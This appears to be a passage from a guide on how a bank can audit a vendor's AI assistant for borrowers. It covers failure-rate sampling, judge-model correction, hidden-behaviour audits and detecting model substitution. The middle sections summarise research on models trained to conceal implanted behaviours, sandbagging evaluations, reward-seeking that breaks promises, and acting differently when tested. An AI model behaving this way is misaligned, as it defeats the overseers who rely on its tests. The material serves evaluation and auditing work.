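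Test conversations can also resemble each other even when none is repeated. If a tester writes 500 messages by filling names and dates into ten templates, the bank has something closer to ten tests than 500. One borrower may also open six conversations in a week. The bank can allow for this with a bootstrap, which means drawing new samples from the results thousands of times to see how much the failure rate varies. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) does this with 15 tasks, always drawing a task together with all five of its runs. Treating each run as independent would typically have made the margins of error about 1.5 times narrower. The method doesn't work when a test has found no failures, because every new sample will also contain none.

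To estimate the overall failure rate, the bank should spend its money on new conversations rather than repeats. Zhou and colleagues found that even unlimited repeats would narrow the margin of error by only 14% for the typical model, and that repeats become worthwhile only when a new problem costs about 3.5 times as much as another run. The bank's main expense is reviewer time, and a repeat takes the same five minutes to review as a new conversation.

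Repeats are more useful for finding situations the assistant handles well only some of the time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) presents a test of 544 questions that most people find easy, arranged in groups of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right every time, across repeated tries and variants, the same five averaged 86%, and the best reached 92%.

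That gap doesn't predict how the arrears assistant will perform, because Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one leading model had already got wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers involved interpreting images, which the assistant doesn't do. But the bank could easily make the same mistake of relying on a single try. If the assistant gives in to a particular plea one time in ten, a single run has a 90% chance of missing it, while ten runs have a 65% chance of catching it. A sensible plan is to run the random sample once and each hard case ten times.

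### Using a model to score the replies

Two thousand conversations are a lot to read, so many testers use a judge model, which is a language model that scores another model's outputs. A judge makes two kinds of mistake. Its sensitivity is the share of real violations that it flags, and its specificity is the share of acceptable conversations that it passes. If q is the true failure rate, then

flagged rate = sensitivity × q + (1 − specificity) × (1 − q)

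Solving this for q gives a correction that epidemiologists have used since the 1970s for imperfect medical tests:

q = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the judge flags 3% of the 2,000 conversations, or 60, and has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%. The corrected rate is 0.01 / 0.88, or about 1.1%, and roughly 40 of the 60 flags are false alarms. If the specificity is 97%, the corrected rate is zero, because false alarms alone would explain all 60 flags. A one-point drop in specificity therefore lowers the estimated failure rate from about twice the vendor's claim to zero.

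The bank therefore has to measure the judge's accuracy by having people label a sample of the same conversations without seeing the judge's scores. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the error margin that includes the uncertainty about the judge's accuracy. That uncertainty is large when the labeled sample is small. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar, and it was right about 91 of the 94 pairs that people had labeled as different. That is a specificity of 96.8%, but with so few pairs the true figure could be between about 91% and 99%.

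Even with 500 labeled conversations, the bank could estimate a specificity of 98% only to within about 1.2 percentage points, so the corrected failure rate could be off by 1.4 points in either direction. To know the failure rate to within 0.2 points, the bank would need about 24,000 labels. The same people could instead read the 2,000 test conversations and get a better answer with a twelfth of the work.

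Lee and colleagues worked out when a judge gives a more precise estimate of the failure rate than people could by labeling test conversations directly. For a failure rate of 0.5%, their formula implies that the judge needs a sensitivity and specificity of about 99.5% each. In their test on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes on which of two answers is better, none of seven judges was accurate enough to beat human labels, though GPT-4.1-mini did beat them on an easier benchmark. A judge is most likely to beat human labels when failures are common, so it may be good enough for scoring the hard cases, but people should score the random sample.

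The bank also has to measure the judge's error rates again for each new version of the assistant, because they can differ between models. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), one judge scored two models' answers to biology questions. Its sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses, was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. The correction divides by this number, so a small value magnifies every error in the labels. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, a correction that used the same error rates for both models gave high confidence that the worse model was better.

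Adding more judges doesn't remove the need for human labels, because models tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges from seven model families were equivalent to about two independent ones. Asking one judge repeatedly is worse. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that, on one benchmark, ten ratings of the same item counted as much as between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings. The judge should at least come from a different developer than the assistant's underlying model. In *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), Arbabi and Kerschbaum kept their judges out of the group of models they compared because a judge may favor its own answers or those of related models.

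A worse problem arises when the automated check flags nothing, because the correction formula then gives zero or a negative number however many defects there are. This happened at a company that takes food and drink orders through an AI agent. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) reports that the company's automated check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, while human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the judge model noted a suspected bug in 125. But its scoring form had categories only for the customer's intent, the brand's tone of voice and personalization, so it filed almost every fault in the shopping cart or order confirmation under tone of voice. The automated check did not use these scores and reacted only to crashes and a few fixed rules.

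The bank can guard against this with little work. It should give the judge a category for each failure in the restated claim, mix 50 conversations containing known bad promises in with the real conversations, and count how many of the 50 reach a human reviewer. These planted failures also help to estimate sensitivity, since a random sample contains too few real failures. The estimate may be too high, because bad promises invented for a test are often more obvious than real ones.

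Once the assistant is live, a judge becomes more useful. Nobody will read 10,000 conversations a month, but a judge can pick out 300 for a person to check. The bank should also have someone read a random sample of the conversations it passed, to find the kinds of failure the judge misses.

### From a rate to a number of borrowers

With a failure rate of 0.5%, the assistant makes 50 bad promises a month at the bank, but it would make 1,000 at a lender with 200,000 conversations a month. If each bad promise does $2,000 of harm, the total at the lender is $2 million a month.

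The uncertainty in the monthly total also grows with volume. Four failures in 1,600 left a range from 0.09% to 0.57%, which for the large lender means about 170 to 1,140 bad promises a month. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), which also multiplies a failure rate by the volume of use, cautions that this treats failures as independent. In practice, failures can cluster. If 4,000 borrowers ask about a new government relief scheme in the same month and the assistant has the rules wrong, most of them may get the same bad promise before anyone notices.

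The large lender therefore has to plan for the failures that its own threshold allows. If an employee needs half an hour to call a borrower and correct a bad promise, correcting 1,000 a month takes 500 hours, which is full-time work for about three people. They can only call the borrowers whose bad promises someone has found.

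## Looking for undisclosed behavior, and what the weights would add

A clean test of 598 random conversations supports "under 0.5%", but it says almost nothing about a behavior that appears once in 100,000 conversations. The chance of seeing it at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)⁵⁹⁸ ≈ 0.6%

The full sample of 2,000 raises the chance only to about 2%. To reach 95%, the bank would need about 300,000 conversations, or two and a half years of its traffic.

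A behavior can be rare overall and still be common in one situation. Suppose one conversation in 50,000 mentions a particular rival lender, and the assistant steers the borrower away from that lender half the time:

overall rate = P(trigger) × P(behavior given trigger) = 1/50,000 × 1/2 = 1/100,000

A tester who wrote ten messages naming that lender would have a 99.9% chance of seeing the steering, but thinking to name that lender is hard. Undisclosed behavior is any tendency the vendor has not reported, whether or not the vendor knows about it, so the bank can't count on anyone to suggest what to test.

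If the bank can name the behavior, it can sometimes forecast how often it will appear. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated for each query the probability that a model would respond with a given behavior. The highest of these probabilities grew predictably as they added queries, which let them forecast behavior across up to a thousand times more queries than they had tested. The bank could try this with bad promises, which it knows how to recognize, but not with a behavior that nobody has thought of.

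### Comparing the assistant with other models

One way to find a good question is to look for topics on which a model answers differently from its competitors. Arbabi and Kerschbaum published a method for this in June 2026, aimed at finding unannounced rules that a provider builds into its model or service for its own reasons. The topics these rules cover often have no agreed right answer, so they asked the target model and a group of baseline models from other companies the same questions, then measured how much the target's answers differed from the others'.

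They measured the distance in two ways. For one, a separate model turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that answers with similar meanings get similar lists. The target's score is

D = average, over all questions, of the average distance between the target's answer and each other model's answer

A one-sided t-test then checks whether the target's score exceeds the baselines' by more than chance would explain. For the other measure, a judge model rates every answer for evasiveness, refusal and slanted framing. If the target gets 8 out of 10 on a question and the baselines' median is 2, the deviation is 6. Arbabi and Kerschbaum take the median deviation across all questions and use a bootstrap to test whether it is larger than the baselines' deviation.

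They applied this to DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that journalists had accused of dodging topics sensitive to the Chinese government. On 100 questions about such topics, R1 on DeepSeek's own service had an embedding score of 0.056, against 0.023 for the baselines. Two judge models rated its median deviation 6 and 7 on the ten-point scale. When Amazon's cloud served R1, it didn't stand out. On 100 politically sensitive questions about the United States, neither version differed significantly from the baselines, so R1 doesn't simply give odd answers about politics in general. The Meta AI chatbot also stood out on 50 questions about Meta, but Llama 4, the model it runs on, did not.

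These results are good evidence that something in DeepSeek's service changed the answers, but they don't show what it was or why it was there. A filter, an instruction in the system prompt or a different version of the weights could each produce the same gap, and the reason might be a legal duty. Arbabi and Kerschbaum say they do not judge whether a provider's choices are legitimate.

Some deviations are unimportant. The embedding test also flagged Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Meta AI chatbot on the American questions, but neither judge found any evasion, so the difference was probably one of style. It makes sense to use embeddings as a cheap first screen and have a judge or a person read whatever they flag. The results also depend on the baselines. Most of those in the study were Western, and a different model might have stood out against a group of Chinese models. Comparing models also won't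 reveal a fault that every model on the market shares, such as being too reassuring to frightened borrowers.

To check the arrears assistant, the bank could build rough equivalents on four other developers' models, using the same policy and the same invented customer records. It could then ask all five assistants about subjects in which the vendor or developer has a stake, such as complaining to a regulator, switching to another lender, or buying insurance from the vendor's parent company. It should add control questions in which nobody has a stake. The bank would still need to suspect particular topics first, because this method only tests the topics it chooses.

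### Searching without a suspicion

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how well an investigator does when it doesn't know what to look for. They made versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a model whose weights anyone can download, and gave each one of 14 hidden behaviors. Some behaviors, such as flattering the user, show up constantly. Others appear only in certain circumstances. For example, one version quietly favors Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. A bank would worry more about the versions that agree with users who are wrong, or that try to make users emotionally attached.

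They implanted each of the 14 behaviors in two ways, with sample conversations that demonstrated it or with documents that described it. They then trained the models not to admit to the behavior, again in two ways. The tougher way used admissions as examples of what not to write. Combining these methods produced 56 models (14 × 2 × 2).

The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. With ordinary chat access, it could set a system prompt and hold a conversation. After writing 25,000 tokens (words or word fragments), it had to submit ten guesses, and another model checked whether any of them matched the hidden behavior. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on every model with each of 13 sets of tools.

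| Tools given to the investigator | Success rate | What they require |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% | A normal API |
| Raw text completion, with a helper model writing many prompts | 58.0% | Text outside the chat format |
| Making the model write the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% | Control over the marker that opens the user's turn |
| Choosing how replies begin, with a helper | 51.6% | Control over the start of the reply |
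| Any of these three without the helper | 34.5–35.0% | The same access as with the helper |
| Reports on ready-made test conversations | 30.9% | A normal API |
| Adjusting the model's internal activity toward honesty | 22.3% | The weights |

The three best tools take the model out of the role in which it learned to hide its behavior. When the version that favors Anthropic's staff had to write the user's messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, so the investigator knew what to ask about. The investigator had rarely found this behavior through ordinary chat, but with this tool it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

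The helper mattered as much as the access. In two-thirds of the runs where the agent had raw text completion but no helper, it never used the text completion. A bank that negotiates for better access may gain nothing if whoever receives it has no plan for using it.

White-box tools helped only on some models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behavior from documents and had the milder training against admissions. They made almost no difference on models trained with sample conversations, and they lowered the success rate by nearly four percentage points on models with the tougher training against admissions. The attempt to force honesty failed because the models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted its effort following them up.

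Buyers have reason to be careful with these percentages, which don't measure false alarms. Every model in the set had something to find, and the investigator, which had ten guesses, would also have made ten guesses about a clean model. The percentages also average over large differences between behaviors. With ordinary chat, the agent found a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but on one model it found opposition to AI regulation in only one run of 16. Repeating an audit therefore helps less than the average suggests, because the audits would often miss the same things. Four audits at 35.5% each would have an 83% chance of at least one success only if their failures were independent. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that behavior implanted by narrow fine-tuning may be easier to find than behavior that emerges in ordinary training. On the other hand, the models available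 by the end of 2026 are much more capable than Haiku 4.5, so a bank that ran this search now would probably do better.

The benchmark's labels can also mislead a buyer. Sheshadri and colleagues call the three best tools black-box because they don't look inside the model, but an ordinary API may not allow any of them. The 35.5% row therefore applies to a bank that can only chat with the assistant, unless its vendor runs an open-weight model and is willing to provide more access.

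### What the weights would add

The best-known case for deeper access is *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, by Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024). They argue that an auditor who can only send queries has to guess which inputs might cause trouble. An auditor with the weights can calculate it. The same kind of derivative that guides training can show how each part of the input affects the chance of a bad reply:

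∂P(bad reply) / ∂(input)

The auditor can use this to find inputs that cause failures and that no person would think of trying. The search is harder with text than with images because words, unlike pixel values, can't be changed by 1%, but researchers have found approximations. Some attacks computed on open models also worked on GPT-4 and Claude 2, so a buyer can get some of the benefit without the vendor's weights.

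Casper and colleagues also think that access to a model's internals gives better evidence that a problem is absent. Suppose an auditor worries that a model panders to users' politics. Black-box tests can only collect examples in which it didn't. With internal access, the auditor can check whether the model's activity distinguishes conservative users from liberal ones. If it doesn't, the model can hardly pander to either. The argument is sound, but a test like this will often be inconclusive. A large language model probably registers what a borrower's surname suggests about her background, but finding this would not show that the model uses the information when it lists her options.

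Their most general point is that a finite number of queries can't guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. This is true, but it matters more for some claims than for others. When the bank estimates a failure rate, it assumes that its sample resembles future conversations, and it can check that assumption as those conversations happen. To verify that the model has no hidden aims, the bank would have to assume that its questions covered every situation that matters, and it can't check that.

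*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any informative audit needs at least black-box access. Queries test how the system actually behaves, whatever its design. An auditor with only R1's weights could have missed any changes DeepSeek's own service made to the answers, because filters and system prompts are not in the weights. For the same reason, someone with the weights of the bank's assistant would still have to test the deployed product.

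AuditBench's results are consistent with Casper and colleagues, even though its best tools were black-box, because anybody who holds the weights can also have the model complete raw text and choose how its replies begin. In that benchmark, the main benefit of having the weights would have been unrestricted use of these simple methods, which raised the success rate from 35.5% to as much as 58.0%. Tools for reading a model's internal activity added much less, though they may improve.

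Training data may be more useful than either. In 2025 Marks and co-authors trained a model to exploit known biases in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then audited it without knowing what was wrong. Three found the hidden objective, as Sheshadri and colleagues report. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), their success relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without those samples failed. The experiment was small, with only four teams and one model, but it is encouraging for the bank because a vendor can let an expert read its fine-tuning examples even when the developer will never release the weights. Those examples would show only the vendor's training of the model, not the developer's.

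Britain's AI Security Institute ran a similar game in which one of its teams built models that deliberately underperformed in tests and another tried to identify them. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, black-box access was not enough to do so. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model can't do something dangerous. This is a serious concern for a buyer that relies on a model's supposed inability to write malware, though a minor one for an assistant that explains mortgage options.

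### When queries are as good as the weights

For small models, queries can be enough. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, trained networks to predict deaths among simulated patients with bleeding around the brain. They planted a false or unexpected relationship in some of the networks and asked GPT-6 Astra to find it. When Astra could run calculations, it found the relationship in all 39 runs, on networks of up to 38,401 weights. It did as well with only the network's predictions as with the weights. One network had learned from records that understated deaths among women farmers over 65, and Astra identified that group in all three runs with the weights and all three without them. When Astra had the weights but couldn't run calculations, it was already unreliable on a network of 3,457 weights.

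A bank that buys a credit score with a secret formula could examine it in much the same way. The result doesn't carry over to the arrears assistant. Liu and Yang's largest networks took 20 inputs, and a small change in a laboratory value usually made only a small change in the predicted risk, so a modest number of queries could map the whole function. For text, a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ possible strings of 20 words, and replacing one lender's name with another's could change the assistant's answer completely. A simple script also did nearly as well as Astra in searching for the misrecorded group, but the script's designers knew what kind of fault to look for.

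### Fine-tuning as a way in

Some methods need more than queries but less than a copy of the weights. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, built five models with hidden behaviors and five matching models without them. Ten kinds of prompting attack could not tell the two groups apart. They then trained each model on blatant examples of the suspected behavior, but let the training change only a small share of the adjustable weights. A model that already had the behavior picked it up faster. They compared the result with full training:

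recovered share = score after limited training / score after full training

They also tried this method on Qwen3.6-35B, an open-weight model from Alibaba that sometimes falsely reports having run code. With 5% of the adjustable weights free to change, the method recovered 64% of that behavior. It recovered none of two other behaviors, lashing out at users and recommending hard drugs, which an earlier large search had not found in the model.

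Kane and colleagues suggest that developers could adapt their fine-tuning services to allow this kind of audit. In the mortgage example, the vendor already uses such a service, so it could run the audit for the bank if the developer added the option. But an auditor first has to name the behavior to look for. Kane and colleagues also have not compared their method with others in a realistic audit.

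Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, found another indirect way to expose hidden behavior. They trained fresh copies of Llama to imitate the answers that some of the AuditBench models gave to everyday questions. Under the most direct questioning, about 22% of the original models' answers disclosed the hidden behavior, compared with about 65% of the copies' answers at their peak. The copies seem to have learned the behavior more readily than they learned to hide it. Most of the gain disappeared when the copy was a smaller Llama that did not share the original's starting weights. A customer of OpenAI or Anthropic doesn't have those starting weights, so this method is mainly useful to developers.

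The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) requires even more access, both to the suspect model's internal activity and to a clean model for comparison. The paper reports that the method found a censorship-like signal in some released models, including Chinese ones, without anyone having to guess the topic first. The bank can't run this method, but it can ask whether the developer has run anything like it.

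### Models that behave differently under test

Everything so far assumes that the model treats a test like any other conversation. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) investigates one reason why it might not. In reinforcement learning, a model may learn to do what its developer intended, or to do whatever it predicts the automated grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards the intended behavior, the two kinds of model act identically, so ordinary tests can't tell them apart.

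Højmark and colleagues separated them by changing what the model had learned about the grader. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in one training run and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents stating that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other on documents that reversed the two preferences. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

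| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78, so by late in the run the model's honesty depended largely on what it had learned about the grader. This shows that training can produce a model whose good behavior depends on who seems to be scoring it. None of these versions had gone through safety training or been used by customers, so the figures don't show that a finished product would break its promises this often.

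A buyer can't repeat this experiment without fine-tuning access. It could instead state in the system prompt who will read the conversation, but Højmark and colleagues avoided this because a capable model may disbelieve the statement or recognize it as a test. In one of their examples, GPT-5.5 identified such a conflict between grader and user as a test and sided with the user.

Even so, the crude version is easy to try. The bank could run its 300 hard conversations twice, with and without a line in the prompt stating that compliance staff review every reply. If the assistant made 6 bad promises with that line and 24 without it, the difference would probably not be due to chance, and the bank would have good evidence that the assistant behaves better when the prompt mentions reviewers. If the numbers were about equal, the bank would learn very little, since the model might have identified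 both runs as tests.

Tests built from real conversations are harder for a model to recognize as tests, which is another reason to replay old transcripts. The most useful check is for reviewers to score a random sample of live conversations after launch, using the same rules. If failures rose from 4 in 2,000 test conversations to 20 in 2,000 live ones, the bank should rule out innocent explanations, such as a difference between the test setup and the live service, before concluding that the model recognized the test.

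*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) states as a theorem that no finite test of behavior can uniquely identify what a system is aligned to if the system adapts to being evaluated. The theorem does not establish how many models adapt this way. Anthropic warns readers of its own audits that a model may behave differently when it recognizes an evaluation. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that black-box audits can also miss a model's loyalty to a particular person when that loyalty appears only in narrow circumstances.

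### Which claims the bank can settle

| Claim about the assistant | Can black-box work refute it? | Can black-box work support it? |
|---|---|---|
| It promises unavailable relief in fewer than 0.5% of conversations | Yes, with a random sample | Yes, for the configuration and period tested |
| It answers questions about rival lenders much as other models do | Yes, by comparison | Yes, for the lenders and questions tried |
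| It never steers borrowers toward the vendor's other products | Yes, with one confirmed example | Only as far as the search was good |
| It behaves the same when nobody is checking | Sometimes, if live results are worse and the setup doesn't explain it | Barely |
| It has no hidden aims | Only if somebody finds the right question, and even then the aim is an inference | No |
| It follows the policy for the reasons its developer intended | No | No |

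For the claims in the middle of the table, the value of finding nothing depends on how likely the search was to find something. If p is the bank's estimate, before the search, that the assistant has some harmful undisclosed behavior, and s is the chance that the search would find it, then after a clean search

remaining probability = p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + 1 − p)

Suppose p is 5%. A search that finds nothing lowers it to 3.3% if the search is as good as the ordinary chat audits in AuditBench (s = 35.5%), to 2.2% if it is as good as the best tool there (58.0%), and to 0.5% if it finds nine behaviors in ten. A report that "our testers found no hidden behavior" is therefore nearly useless without an estimate of s.

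The bank can get a rough estimate by borrowing the design of the auditing games. A member of staff makes ten copies of the assistant and adds a secret instruction to the system prompt of five, for example to discourage complaints whenever a borrower mentions an ombudsman. The testers then search all ten without knowing which were changed. If they find two of the five instructions and wrongly flag one clean copy, the bank knows roughly how much to trust them when they report that the real assistant is clean. The estimate will probably overstate the testers' reliability, because an instruction in a prompt is likely easier to expose than a behavior learned in training.

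Exercises like this don't help with the last two rows. For those, the bank depends on searches by the developer and by outside evaluators with deeper access, and on limiting what the assistant could do if those searches missed something.

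## Checking that the model in use is the model that was tested

The bank's results so far all describe one configuration, tested over a few weeks. Borrowers may reach a different configuration, somebody may change the model, or the vendor may train it further. Any of these can make a test result out of date, even if the product's name and appearance on the website stay the same.

### Testing one product and using another

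Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, a nonprofit checked how seven AI products answered voters' questions. The group, Innovating for the Public Good (2026), reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that in an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example about a deadline. One in three of Claude's answers was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's.

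McQue (2026) covered a nonprofit's findings for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarizes the companies' replies. Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active because the researchers did part of their work through an API. The nonprofit said it had checked Claude's API answers against its web answers and found them comparable.

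Both could be right, because some safeguards are in the application rather than the model. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Claude's elections data integration* describes a banner on Claude.ai that points people who ask about voter registration to TurboVote, a nonpartisan source. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes official voting information built into ChatGPT. A voter on the website could therefore get the same wrong date as a tester using the API, but with a link to the right one. "Comparable" doesn't include an error count for each route, which would show whether the answers themselves differed.

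The same argument came up in the 2024 election season. According to Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises*, companies said its reporters had missed the safeguards because they had tested the models through APIs. Anthropic said at the time that its election safeguards would reach the Claude chatbot first, and that it hoped to improve the API version later.

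The bank's borrowers, like the testers, reach the model through an API. If the vendor answered a poor test result by pointing to protections in the developer's chat application, the bank should therefore count that objection as a reason for concern.

The bank can make the same mistake with its own product if it tests the assistant at a special endpoint and borrowers use the website. The two may have different filters, or one may have an older prompt. To check, the bank can run its 300 hard conversations through both routes on the same day and compare the results case by case:

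| | Website kept to the policy | Website broke the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Test endpoint kept to the policy | 260 | 16 |
| Test endpoint broke the policy | 4 | 20 |

In this invented example, the endpoint fails 24 times and the website 36 times. From the totals alone, the gap could easily be chance (p is about 0.10). But the two routes disagree in 20 cases, with only the website failing in 16 and only the endpoint failing in 4. If the routes were the same, a split at least that uneven would happen only about 1% of the time. The bank should therefore find out what differs before it relies on the endpoint's results.

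### Comparing stored answers with fresh ones

Models also change after testing, sometimes by accident. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) lists recent cases. In three incidents in 2025, a rogue employee or a bad update changed the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok. The same year, infrastructure bugs made the answers of Anthropic's Claude worse. The bugs went unnoticed for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

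A changed model usually words its answers differently, even when the answers are just as good. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, used this to build a two-sample test, which asks whether two sets of answers could have come from the same source. For the arrears assistant it would work like this:

1. During validation, the bank sends 25 fixed messages ten times each and stores the 250 replies, along with the settings.

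2. Later it sends the same 25 messages ten times each with the same settings.

3. A program takes pairs of replies to the same message and calculates their similarity, which is the share of positions at which both have the same character.

4. It averages the similarity of old replies to each other (S_old), of new replies to each other (S_new), and of old replies to new ones (S_between). The distance between the two sets is

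distance = S_old + S_new − 2 × S_between

5. It shuffles the old and new replies to each message together, deals them into two random piles, and calculates the distance again. It repeats this 1,000 times. If the real distance is larger than 950 of the shuffled ones, the bank concludes that something has changed, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

If nothing has changed, the three averages are about equal and the distance is close to zero. If S_old is 0.31, S_new is 0.30 and S_between is 0.26, the distance is 0.09. The shuffles show whether that is more than chance would produce.

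Gao and colleagues tried the method on models they had altered themselves, by having each model continue 25 short Wikipedia passages. With ten continuations per passage, the test caught a typical alteration 77.4% of the time. The alterations included watermarks and quantization, which means storing the weights less precisely to make the model cheaper to run. The test could also often detect fine-tuning on computer code, although the passages were unrelated to code.

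A test in the summer of 2024 compared answers from nine companies that hosted Meta's Llama models with answers from the weights Meta had published. Of 31 endpoints, 11 differed. At a 5% false-alarm rate, chance would explain only one or two of those. Some endpoints were further from Meta's weights than a completely different model would have been. These figures are out of date because both the models and the hosts' software have changed, but the test is still useful, and each audit cost less than a dollar.

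A positive result doesn't show that anyone cheated, because a host that sets one option wrongly can produce the same distance as a host that secretly saves money. The result doesn't show harm either, so the bank would still have to rerun its policy tests to learn whether the new version makes more bad promises.

The test is also weak when only some requests go to a different model. If a share a of the replies comes from the other model, then

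distance = a² × distance if every reply came from the other model

At a = 16%, the distance is only 2.6% of what a full replacement would produce. *API-TAIL* (2026) addresses this case by looking for a few answers that are very unlikely under the claimed model. Partial substitution adds such answers, while an honest host's choices, such as a different temperature or a default system prompt, shift all the answers a little. But calculating how unlikely an answer is requires the claimed model's probabilities, which buyers of closed models rarely have.

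### What a buyer of a closed model can compare

Gao and colleagues could compare hosts with the original because anyone can download Llama. Some later methods depend even more on the model being downloadable. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) presents a test in which the tester runs a full copy of the claimed model. According to *DiFR* (2025), the tester takes one answer from the API and typically 100 from the copy for each prompt, then checks whether the API's answers are spread evenly across the range of the copy's answers.

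Customers cannot download GPT-6 Astra, but a buyer of the standard model could at least compare a reseller's version with the developer's own API. *KBF* (2026) does this by using the limits of a model's knowledge as a fingerprint. Across 16 commercial endpoints, it detected all 155 substitutions that would have saved a reseller a meaningful amount of money, and it raised no false alarms on 16 controls where the model had not been substituted. With only 16 controls, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 17%.

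The bank can't make even that comparison, because the vendor fine-tuned the model and the fine-tuned version isn't on the developer's public price list. It can only compare the assistant's current answers with its earlier ones. If the host had served a cheaper model from the first day, the test would miss it because the old and new answers would match. The bank may then have paid too much, but its measured failure rate would still describe the product that borrowers use, because it validated whatever was answering its messages at the time. The bank has to store the answers during validation, since it can't collect them later.

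Newer methods make the comparison with earlier answers cheaper or more sensitive. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) found that the word probabilities some APIs return are enough to detect a single step of fine-tuning. Chauvin and colleagues need only the words. They look for inputs for which the model's two likeliest opening words are almost tied. If the words have scores z₁ and z₂, and no other word comes close, the chance of the first is

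P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(z₁ − z₂)/τ))

where τ is the temperature, the setting that controls how random the draw is. In an exact tie, each word appears half the time. Suppose an update raises z₁ by 0.05. At a temperature of 1, the chance of the first word moves from 50% to 51%, which nobody would notice. At a temperature of 0.01, it jumps to 99%.

To find such inputs, Chauvin and colleagues sent random inputs three times each at the lowest temperature and kept those that produced more than one opening word. On most commercial APIs, this took fewer than 1,500 requests. They tried the method on 131 endpoints from 34 providers, and it cost about a thirtieth as much as the next best method that uses only the text of the answers. The bank would need an endpoint that lets it set the temperature, which a website's chat window doesn't allow.

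Harmless changes will also trigger such a sensitive test. A new graphics card or a software update on the host's machines can alter the opening words. The bank should use the test as a cheap alarm that prompts a closer look, and should not withdraw the assistant on an alarm alone.

### Letting the provider prove it

Jin and colleagues described how customers of hosted models depend on the provider's word, and built a system called AFTUNE to reduce this dependence. Before any contract, the developer publishes the base model's hash, a short code that would change if anyone altered a single weight. During fine-tuning, the provider divides the work into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model and a few training steps. It records the numbers that enter and leave each block and sends their hashes to the client. At this stage the provider doesn't know which blocks the client will check.

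Afterward, the client picks some blocks at random. A trusted execution environment repeats the calculations for those blocks and compares the results with the record. This environment is a sealed area of a processor that can prove which program it is running. The client learns whether the two match but never sees the model's weights. The same procedure can check whether a particular answer came from the agreed model.

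A few checks can be enough to catch a large fraud. If the provider has corrupted 100 of 1,000 blocks and the client checks ten, the chance of catching it is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

Small changes are harder to find. In one setup for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, a client would have to check half the blocks to have a 50% chance of detecting that a provider had altered 10% of the weights.

On that model and one with 14 billion weights, AFTUNE made training 11% to 36% slower and answers 4% to 15% slower. The records for 2,048 training examples took up 131 to 304 gigabytes. Each answer added roughly 1 to 4 megabytes, and checking one took 6 to 27 seconds. If the arrears assistant writes 80,000 replies a month, storing a month's records would take at most 300 gigabytes, which is cheap, though the largest commercial models would need more.

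This overhead seems reasonable for a bank that has a serious reason to distrust a host, but only the provider can build the system in. In the mortgage example, the vendor would be the developer's client, so the bank would also need the right to see the vendor's checks. Many models calculate with low-precision numbers, and at the common 16-bit setting, rounding errors can be as large as the changes caused by deliberately manipulating an answer. Jin and colleagues therefore recommend at least 32-bit precision for checking answers.

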